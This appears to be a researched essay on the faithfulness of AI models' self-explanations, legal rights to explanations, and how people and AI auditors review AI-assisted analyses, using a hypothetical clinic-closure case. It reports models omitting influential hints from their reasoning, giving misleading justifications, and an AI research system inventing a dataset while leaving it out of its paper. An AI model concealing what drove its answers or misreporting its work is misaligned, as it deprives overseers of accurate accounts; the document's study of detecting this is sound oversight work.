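In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether AI models' accounts of their reasoning include what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a hint changed the model's answer, a faithful account would have included it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accounts did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Accounts that omitted the hint also tended to be longer, so a long account is not evidence of a faithful one.

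The county's analyst could give the agent a hint without meaning to. If the request includes "I expect clinic 17 will be on the list", that remark may affect how the agent defines need and may not appear in the agent's reasoning.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint. When a hint invited models to agree with someone's suggestion, they disclosed it 53.9% of the time.

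A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. An office that keeps only the final answers will lose most of the disclosures, whether models systematically suppress the information, as Young infers, or leave it out because the answers are short.

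Newer tests try to rule out coincidence. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model gets right without help, and adds a hint towards a wrong answer. Its score is

disclosure rate = (answers changed to the hinted one, with the hint acknowledged) / (answers changed to the hinted one)

A model is unlikely to arrive at the same wrong answer by chance, so a change is good evidence that the hint caused it.

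Reasoning can also go wrong in ways that don't involve hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask whether each written step matters to the answer, whether the answer depends on the steps, whether the account includes every important cause, and whether the logic is sound. One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its internal computation found that it combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as taught in school.

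Barez and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. About 22% treated the written reasoning as a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that hint tests count incomplete accounts as false ones. Any short text must leave out most of a model's computation. In some models, more than half of the accounts that hint tests classed as unfaithful were faithful by other tests. Giving models more attempts and more room to write raised disclosure of the hints to as much as 90% in some settings.

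This is a fair criticism of the tests but less reassuring for someone affected by a decision. A person who receives three true reasons, but not the fourth, which decided the outcome, will spend their appeal arguing about the wrong things.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model might assess a patient for heart disease and explain its answer. If age was decisive, someone who has read the explanation should be better at predicting the model's answer for an otherwise identical patient of a different age. Their measure is

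gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain from explanations is the share of an observer's errors that they remove, so an increase in accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

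However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every observer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. The observers in this study were other language models and the questions all had two possible answers, so explanations of messier decisions may help people either more or less than they helped the observers. Written reasoning still seems to contain information about a model's behaviour, but a reader can't tell from the text which explanations are misleading.

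### Why a rerun is stronger evidence

GPT-5.2's principle sounded reasonable, and only the second run revealed the problem with it. An account written afterwards can read equally well whether it is true or false, so reading it more carefully may not help. Rerunning the analysis with one input changed can produce a result that contradicts the account.

Suppose the county's agent explains that it ranked the clinics "purely on patient need", but a reviewer suspects that the analyst's remark about clinic 17 influenced the ranking. The reviewer can test this by restoring the saved data, model version and settings, then running the analysis with and without the remark and changing nothing else. Each version needs several runs because a model can give different answers to the same request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive for this reason. If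 clinic 17 is in the bottom three in nine of ten runs with the remark and two of ten without it, the remark almost certainly affected the clinic's rank.

A null result is harder to interpret. If the request also included a memo proposing to close clinic 17, either the memo or the remark might have been enough on its own, in which case deleting only one would change nothing. The reviewer should then delete both. Reruns also show that an input mattered without showing how. A sensible approach is to use the model's explanation to choose which inputs to change, then use the reruns to decide whether to believe the explanation.

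### Rights to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

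The court held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

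The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful, so an office could not meet it by asking a language model to write a plausible justification for a refusal. The ruling also supports writing separately for different readers. A reviewer needs the full log, but sending it to the customer would not fulfil the duty to explain. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the purpose of the explanation as enabling the person to understand and challenge the decision.

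The AI Act also lets people affected by some AI-assisted decisions ask the organisation responsible for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, this right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that this right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide such a right.

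Article 86 is outside the chapter whose duties the EU postponed to December 2027, so an office should take legal advice before assuming it has until then to comply.

Neither right fits well when the AI supplied only a summary or background analysis. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA extended that category to scores on which someone else "draws strongly". *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes this as a broad reading. But the score in SCHUFA was a probability, and no ruling cited here extends the category to written text. Article 86 requires only that the decision rest on the system's output, so it can apply even when an official weighs other evidence. However, a tool that only summarises may be exempt from high-risk status, in which case the Article 86 right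 does not apply.

| What the AI supplied | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A score that settles nearly every case | Explanation of how the system used the person's data | Only for anything the GDPR leaves out |
| A high-risk system's recommendation, which an official weighs with other evidence | Probably nothing, unless the official draws strongly on it | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
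| A summary of the person's file, from an exempt tool | Probably nothing | Nothing |
| A ranking of clinics | Nothing | Nothing |

Someone whose file an AI has summarised may still have a simpler option, which is to ask for the summary itself. The GDPR gives people access to their personal data, and the court noted that this includes data an organisation has generated about them. A summary of someone's medical history would normally qualify. Comparing the summary with the file may reveal more than an explanation would, but the person can only ask for it if they know it exists.

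### Two letters about clinic 17

Patients of clinic 17 have neither of these rights to an explanation, but the county can still give them one. Suppose the board had voted on the original ranking, before anyone found the fault. The county might have sent patients this letter:

> We have decided to close clinic 17 after reviewing 120,000 visit records. We compared patient need across all 40 clinics and found that demand was lower at this one. Closing it will let us direct resources to where patients need them most.

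It sounds reasonable, and its author may have believed every word. But it gives patients nothing to check, and they can only reply that they disagree. This letter is different:

> The board voted to close clinic 17 because it had the second-lowest number of visits of our 40 clinics. An AI agent counted 1,200 visits there last year. It did not count visits with no recorded postcode. The clinic would have stayed open with more than 1,650 visits. We did not consider how ill patients are or how far they would have to travel. The figures for every clinic are on our website. If you write to us within 28 days to say you think we have made a mistake, the board will look at the decision again before the clinic closes.

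The county doesn't know about the fault when it sends this letter, but the letter gives people who know the clinic a chance to find what the analyst and the board missed. A receptionist who checks in nearly 60 patients a week would know that 1,200 a year is far too low, and could guess why from the sentence about postcodes. A patient with no bus to another clinic could object that the board ignored distance.

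The letter would also bring in more complaints, some of them mistaken, that staff would have to answer. That is a modest amount of extra work when the closure is irreversible. Drafting the letter might even spare the county that work, because somebody writing "it did not count visits with no recorded postcode" could well ask how many there were.

### Do explanations only raise trust?

Some researchers doubt that explanations improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. They answered 37.0% correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Then seeing an explanation left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8%, but raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

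In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) studied 320 people who predicted students' results or adults' incomes. People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutrally worded explanation than when it came alone, but no style of explanation made them more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

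Lukassen and colleagues turned Shapley values into prose and found that the prose raised readers' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks. A control experiment suggested that the presence of text raised confidence, regardless of its content. The readers were language models standing in for people, so the findings are weaker evidence of how a board would respond.

Other results are more encouraging. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school entrance test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, higher than the AI itself. People who saw explanations by human experts scored 55.5%. Those who saw the AI's explanations corrected 47.5% of its errors, still less than half, compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers.

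A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a logical argument using only what is on the page, but they can't check an explanation of why a particular clerk probably earns more than $50,000. Some of the gain may also be due to the newer model that wrote the explanations for the logic questions. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes earlier experiments consistent with the idea that checkable material helps. In those experiments, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones.

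Palod and colleagues tested whether it helps to argue both sides. They showed people difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
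| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The model's reasoning helped people accept right answers and made no difference to how often they accepted wrong ones. This result is more favorable than the researchers' conclusion that one-sided arguments and reasoning texts persuade people without informing them. People shown arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers least often, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

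Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether an explanation was faithful. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, even though a different model had written it after the answer was produced. They rated the model's actual reasoning helpful in 56.5% of cases. An office that chooses explanations by asking readers which they like may end up with the most persuasive ones.

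The objection therefore applies strongly to a paragraph that defends the agent's ranking, but much less to an explanation that readers can check. For each clinic near the cut-off, the county could give the board the arguments for and against closing it, with the figures behind each. The analyst could test a draft by leaving the faulty count of 1,200 in it, showing it to a few colleagues, and seeing whether any of them ask what happened to the other visits.

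## Reviewing the analysis before it is used

Researchers test review by planting errors in an analysis, varying what the reviewers can see, and counting how many errors they find. So far, AI reviewers that can search a full record have done well, while people who have only an explanation or a trace to read have done much worse.

### AI auditors with and without the record

Some AI systems carry out a whole research project, from the idea to the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether another AI could find four kinds of flaw in such projects. The test used 200 projects for each kind of flaw, half of which had it. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each project had the flaw, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code together.

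| Flaw | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code too |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable test datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of success | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best result | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless to the auditor. Luo and colleagues also report an F1 score, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms:

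F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of flaws found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of flaws missed. The score rose from 0.48 to 0.75 with the logs and code. The logs could reveal what the papers left out. In one run, a system invented its own dataset and wrote in its log that this would be faster, but its paper did not mention that the dataset was invented.

Unlike a real reviewer, the auditor knew which flaw to look for. The researchers had also inserted some flaws by hand, which may have made them easier to find. Even with the full record, the auditor raised a false alarm on 30.0% of the sound projects, down from 44.3%. If one project in ten had a flaw, an auditor with these rates would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and only about 8 of those flags would be right.

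A newer auditor did far better with a record designed for searching. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint after every query. Audit agents can search the checkpoints, code and logs to answer questions about the work. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They did this five times, with a different selection each time. An auditor running GPT-5.6-Sol found the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it had the record, and 0.268 when it had only the report.

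The auditor did less well with records from two other research systems, and its misses show that how a record is organised matters, as well as whether it is complete. In one case, the altered report raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary referred to another output for the true figure instead of stating it. In another, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning about the test method because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. The county could make an auditor's work easier by putting the record counts for every step in one file.

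This experiment tested only whether a report matched its record, not whether the analysis was sound. The county's report might well pass such a test, since query 4 did return 1,200 visits for clinic 17.

### People with and without the record

Queen and colleagues also gave eight machine learning researchers an hour each to review an AI-written paper containing 36 planted errors. Four had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, which could read the record but not change or rerun anything.

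| | Paper and code | Checkpoints and audit agent too |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper reports that audit agents helped people do "nine times" better and find 14 times as many errors. The first figure is based on the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, which was 42.4% with audit agents and 4.8% without. The second is based on the average number of planted errors each person found, which was 3.50 with them and 0.25 without. The 4.8% may be unfair to the group without audit agents, since some of the other 20 problems that group reported could have been real errors that nobody had planted.

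Both multiples look large partly because the comparison group found almost nothing. Its four members found only one planted error in total, and a second would have cut the multiple of 14 to 7. People with an audit agent still missed about 90% of the planted errors, but the researchers had removed the easy ones beforehand. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human peer reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in manuscripts.

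The comparison group also had no checkpoints, and the rules barred it from using any AI tool, even an AI-enabled editor. The study therefore can't show whether the fuller record or the AI help made the difference. A third group with the checkpoints and an ordinary keyword search would help to separate the two effects.

Other studies suggest that giving people more to read is not enough to help them find flaws reliably. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of AI analyses of a television company's sales. The researchers had checked that the explanations matched the code. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, had them restate its methods, and offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Participants still did not consistently detect any of the flaws,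 and all ten missed some of the serious ones.

One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Participants were generally better at spotting faulty logic than at spotting omissions, so a board might not notice that its report leaves out 1,800 of a clinic's visits.

In a follow-up with 18 people, Virk and Liu divided each explanation into clear steps. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the pricing flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw two alternative methods for each step, though the alternatives seemed to help on other tasks. These groups are too small to settle which layout is best, but numbered steps take very little effort to try.

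A trace can also reassure people when it shouldn't. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent compared the cost of annual passes and day tickets at an aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of the six people affected noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

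People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. In the second study, participants identified 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a display that linked each requirement and assumption to its evidence in the trace. People who found an error took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 without it. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% with the display and 72.9% without it, but people who wrongly accepted an answer were more certain, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement contributed to this added confidence.

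### Automation bias and time pressure

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the board would by closing clinic 17 because of its place in the table. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, as the analyst did with the missing visits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

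AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, AI advice led them to correct a wrong judgement 29 times and to abandon a right one 38 times. These harmful changes occurred in about 7% of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so experts must have followed wrong advice more than 7% of the time when they received it. Time pressure did not change the rate of harmful changes, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

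In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI agent, which sometimes wrote code that passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. People fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks where this happened. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix it, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a review worked.

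Participants went beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 tasks, but they checked something the task specifically required in only 40. These checks produced evidence of the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those the participants didn't recognise it.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example supplied with the task would not. People who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, though some of the extra time was probably spent on the repair.

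A recent failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. They treat that last figure as suggestive because it comes from six people.

Many reviewers have less time than these participants took. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that court staff typically spend about four minutes checking a case in which the plaintiff may win because the defendant hasn't responded. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), all three teams working to a deadline struggled to get through their AI tools' output. One team stopped using AI to design its experiment, where a mistake would have been hardest to undo.

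Reviewers' beliefs about the error rate also affect how thoroughly they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which the reviewers seem to have been language models, not people. When their instructions put the error rate at 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When the instructions gave the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. People may respond differently, but an office that has measured its tool's error rate should tell its reviewers that rate.

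Most of this evidence comes from small groups doing artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds across the field. Staff who know their own clinics might notice errors that a stranger would miss, but they might also check less than participants who knew they were being watched. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 software developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rules of thumb, not full review.

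### A review in six steps

These failures suggest giving reviewers specific things to check, starting with quick checks that have large consequences. The times below are rough estimates for an analysis the size of the county's, because nobody has tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Who can do it | Time | What it would find in the clinic analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | A board member or service manager | 20 minutes | The agent took "need" to mean visits |
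| 2. Data | Someone who knows the records system | 40 minutes | The data leave out people who never got an appointment |
| 3. Exclusions | Anyone who can use a spreadsheet | 30 minutes | Clinic 17 lost 60% of its visits |
| 4. Code | An analyst who did not do the original work | 2 hours | Query 4 drops visits without a postcode |
| 5. Claims | A careful reader with the notes from step 4 | 1 hour | "Visits" should read "visits with a recorded postcode" |
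| 6. Rerun | An analyst | 1 hour, and a few dollars for the agent | The ranking changes when the visits go back in |

**Question.** The reviewer compares what the board asked with what the agent measured. Before opening the ranking, the reviewer should also write down which clinics they expect at the bottom, and why. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first and still gave up some correct ones, so writing down expectations helps but is not enough. The written expectations are mainly useful here for prompting a question if a clinic everyone knows is busy ranks second from bottom.

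**Data.** The reviewer confirms the version, the dates and the number of records, then writes a sentence about who is missing from the data. This sentence should be compulsory because the professionals in Virk and Liu's study often overlooked what was missing.

**Exclusions.** The reviewer counts each clinic's records before and after every step that could remove any. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) lists sample restrictions and the treatment of missing values among the unstated choices that stop other researchers from reproducing a result.

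**Code.** A second analyst reads the query and tries it on a small case with a known answer, like the equal charge and refund. They could invent a clinic with ten visits, four without a postcode. The count should be ten, but query 4 would return six. This is better than asking the agent to "check the code" without saying what to look for, as some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did.

The reviewer checks that the report labels each figure according to what the query counted. They also mark every claim, such as "least needed", that no query could establish.

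**Rerun.** This check comes last because faulty code gives the same wrong figures every time it is run. The analyst first runs the saved code on the saved data, which should give exactly the same figures. Published results often can't be reproduced. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in the journal *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. The analyst then has an agent redo the work several times from the original question, because another sound analysis might disagree.

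The whole review takes about five and a half hours, a short time for a decision that closes three clinics but far too long to spend on every summary an office produces. A board that receives the papers the evening before a vote could still do the first three steps in 90 minutes, which would have been enough to expose the fault.

### How many items to check

An office that produces hundreds of summaries has to check a sample. If a proportion p of the items contain an error, and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of meeting at least one error is

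1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At an error rate of 5%, the chance that each item is correct is 0.95. The chance that 59 in a row are correct is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so a reviewer who checks 59 items has a 95% chance of meeting at least one error. If errors are rarer, the reviewer must check many more items to have the same chance.

| Error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting an error | Time at 3 minutes each |
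|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 42 minutes |
| 10% | 29 | About 1½ hours |
| 5% | 59 | About 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | About 15 hours |

If all 59 items are sound, the office can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, but it can't conclude that there are no errors. A rate just below 5% would mean nearly 500 faulty summaries in 10,000.

Estimating an error rate takes more checks than finding a single error. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students compared 200 random passages from financial analysts' reports with an AI's description of each. They counted a description as accurate only if it reflected all the information in the passage, and judged 73% accurate. At that rate, ten checks would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one error. About 200 checks were enough to place the accuracy between roughly 67% and 79%.

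The formula also assumes the reviewer recognises every error they meet. Suppose they recognise only 39%, the share of hidden defects that people fixed in *Looks Fine to Me*. The chance of finding an error in 59 checks then falls from 95% to about 69%, and getting back to 95% takes about 150 checks. If reviewers are tired or rushed, it may be better to give them fewer items and more time for each.

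Random samples are weakest when the errors are concentrated in one group. The county's agent dropped 8% of all visit records, so a sample of 59 from the original file would probably contain four or five dropped records. But there is a 41% chance that none of them would come from the worst-affected clinic, clinic 17. A sample drawn from the records that query 4 counted could not contain any dropped records, however large it was.

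The usual remedy is to sample each group separately. Ten records from each of the 40 clinics would mean 400 checks, and about six of the ten from clinic 17 would be missing from the agent's count. For visit records, software can count every exclusion in seconds, so sampling is unnecessary. A person has to read summaries, so the choice of groups matters more. The Home Office's sample of 203 asylum summaries would include only about four from a nationality that made up 2% of cases. An office should take extra items from groups where the tool is most likely to fail, such as very long files or translated interviews, and from groups where an error would do the most harm.

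### Using AI to review AI

An AI auditor can read a whole log in minutes, and its criticisms can be better than a person's. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper averaged 48.2%. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were unlike any that a human reviewer had raised.

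But a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person. Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same issue 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of people. Some of this overlap may be good, since two reviewers who both notice the most serious flaw will agree. But the overlap also means that if three AI reviewers find nothing wrong, this is weaker evidence that the analysis is sound than if three people find nothing wrong. The AI reviewers shared weaknesses too. They often didn't know the conventions of a specialised field, lost track of material spread over many files, and exaggerated minor problems.

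Using models from different companies reduces the risk that they will miss the same errors, but does not remove it. In *YouRA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently checked whether AI-written papers had used real, synthetic or fabricated data, and agreed in 85 of 90 cases. The files usually contained the answer, so this agreement is fairly good evidence that the models were right. Agreement that a measure of need is "reasonable" would be much weaker evidence, because both models may have learned the same habits from similar text.

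Somebody therefore has to check the auditor's work. The auditor should work in a fresh session, preferably with a different company's model, and be able to read the record but not alter it. It should cite the line of code or log entry behind each problem it reports, and a person should check that source before acting on the report. One participant in the DiscoveryAgent study made a similar check when the audit agent reported a numerical error. The participant pointed to a figure in the paper that contradicted the claim, and the agent withdrew it.

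Opening the entries exposes false alarms but not missed errors. To estimate how many errors the auditor misses, an office can repeat the DiscoveryAgent experiment on a small scale by altering ten claims in an old report and giving the auditor the altered report with the original record. The alterations should include removed caveats as well as wrong numbers. The office should count how many altered claims the auditor finds and how many sound ones it flags. With only ten altered claims, an auditor that finds nine could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The office should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

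The county could also test an auditor on a real error. It could provide the original report and log, without asking about exclusions, and see whether the auditor notices clinic 17's missing visits.

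## Deciding who answers for the result

Suppose no reviewer, human or AI, had noticed the missing visits, and the board had closed clinic 17. A patient who asked who had made the mistake could get three different answers, all true. The board members relied on their staff's analysis. The analyst only ran the agent and passed on its table, labelled as support for the board's decision. The vendor tells customers in its terms not to use the agent for decisions about access to healthcare. Nobody answers for the postcode filter, although the table in effect determined which clinics would close.

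Officials have defended decisions by citing their use of AI. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) describes a dispute in Tasmania over how many jobs a luxury hotel would create. The state's Treasury questioned the developer's figures, but planning officials said they had deemed them "reasonable" after using Microsoft's Copilot, an answer that doesn't show what anyone checked.

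### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for the outcome. He preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected simply blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the mistake, and he rejected blaming the whole organisation because that excuses everyone in it. The county's analyst didn't know about the filter, but could have discovered it by adding up 40 numbers, so ignorance is a weak excuse.

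In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers and operators may be unable to predict or control what the machines do, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they can't control. The clinic case doesn't fit this account well. Nobody could have been sure in advance that the agent would drop records without a postcode, but anyone who could read database code could have opened query 4 before the vote. The account fits better when a fault appears only across many outputs. A social worker who reads one summary of a woman's care record can't tell that the model would have described a man differently, although even then somebody chose to use the tool without testing it.

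In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned of the opposite danger. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to handle a situation they did not understand. An asylum caseworker could end up in a similar position if they must read every transcript but their managers care most about the number of decisions.

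These accounts make it harder to choose a remedy, because naming someone who must answer prevents a responsibility gap but can also create a crumple zone. If the county made its analyst sign for everything, journalists could report who was answerable, but the next analysis could still go wrong in the same way.

One reply is that institutions can assign responsibility in advance instead of working out who was responsible after a failure. The law already makes employers answer for their staff's negligence, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Thompson later proposed also making particular people responsible for the design of an organisation, so that somebody has to repair the process behind a failure. According to the Oberon Review, Australia's government plans to take this approach through standard contract clauses under which consultants "remain fully responsible for the services they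 deliver", whether or not they use generative AI.

The reply is convincing as long as the person named has the authority to stop the work and enough information and time to judge it. They may still have to answer for an error that was not their fault. That is fair if answering means explaining what happened and correcting it, but much less fair if it means losing their job.

### Robodebt: an average treated as proof

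Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used simple arithmetic, not AI, to look for welfare overpayments going back to 2010. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly across the year.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stopped work and claimed benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The student's yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Applying that average to the 13 fortnights on benefits makes it look as if the student hid A$13,000 of income. The average is correct, but it isn't evidence of what the student earned in any particular fortnight. The inquiry's expert witness on averaging explained in The Conversation that the method in effect assumed stable earnings all year, which is unlikely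 for students and for people who don't work standard full-time hours.

A mismatch of this kind is a reason to ask the student about it, but the scheme treated it as proof of a debt unless the student could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

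Many officials contributed to this. LSJ, a journal for lawyers in New South Wales, reports that the Department of Social Services raised the need for new legislation in January and February 2015. The minister, Scott Morrison, then signed a document that mentioned a possible need for it. But the cabinet proposal did not disclose the use of averaging, so ministers could not have learned from it how the scheme would calculate debts.

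A royal commission, set up in 2022, was needed to establish who had known what. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) puts the commission's budget at about A$30 million. The government produced more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, was responsible for a department that ran an unlawful programme. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that Campbell called her failure to correct the proposal's misleading effect an "oversight", and that Holmes thought such an oversight would have been extraordinary for someone so senior.

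The cabinet paper could have stated the method in one sentence and named the official who vouched that it was lawful. That official would then have had a strong reason to get legal advice in 2015.

### Deloitte's undisclosed use of AI

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check a computer system. The system supports the rules under which jobseekers can lose benefits for missing their obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist.

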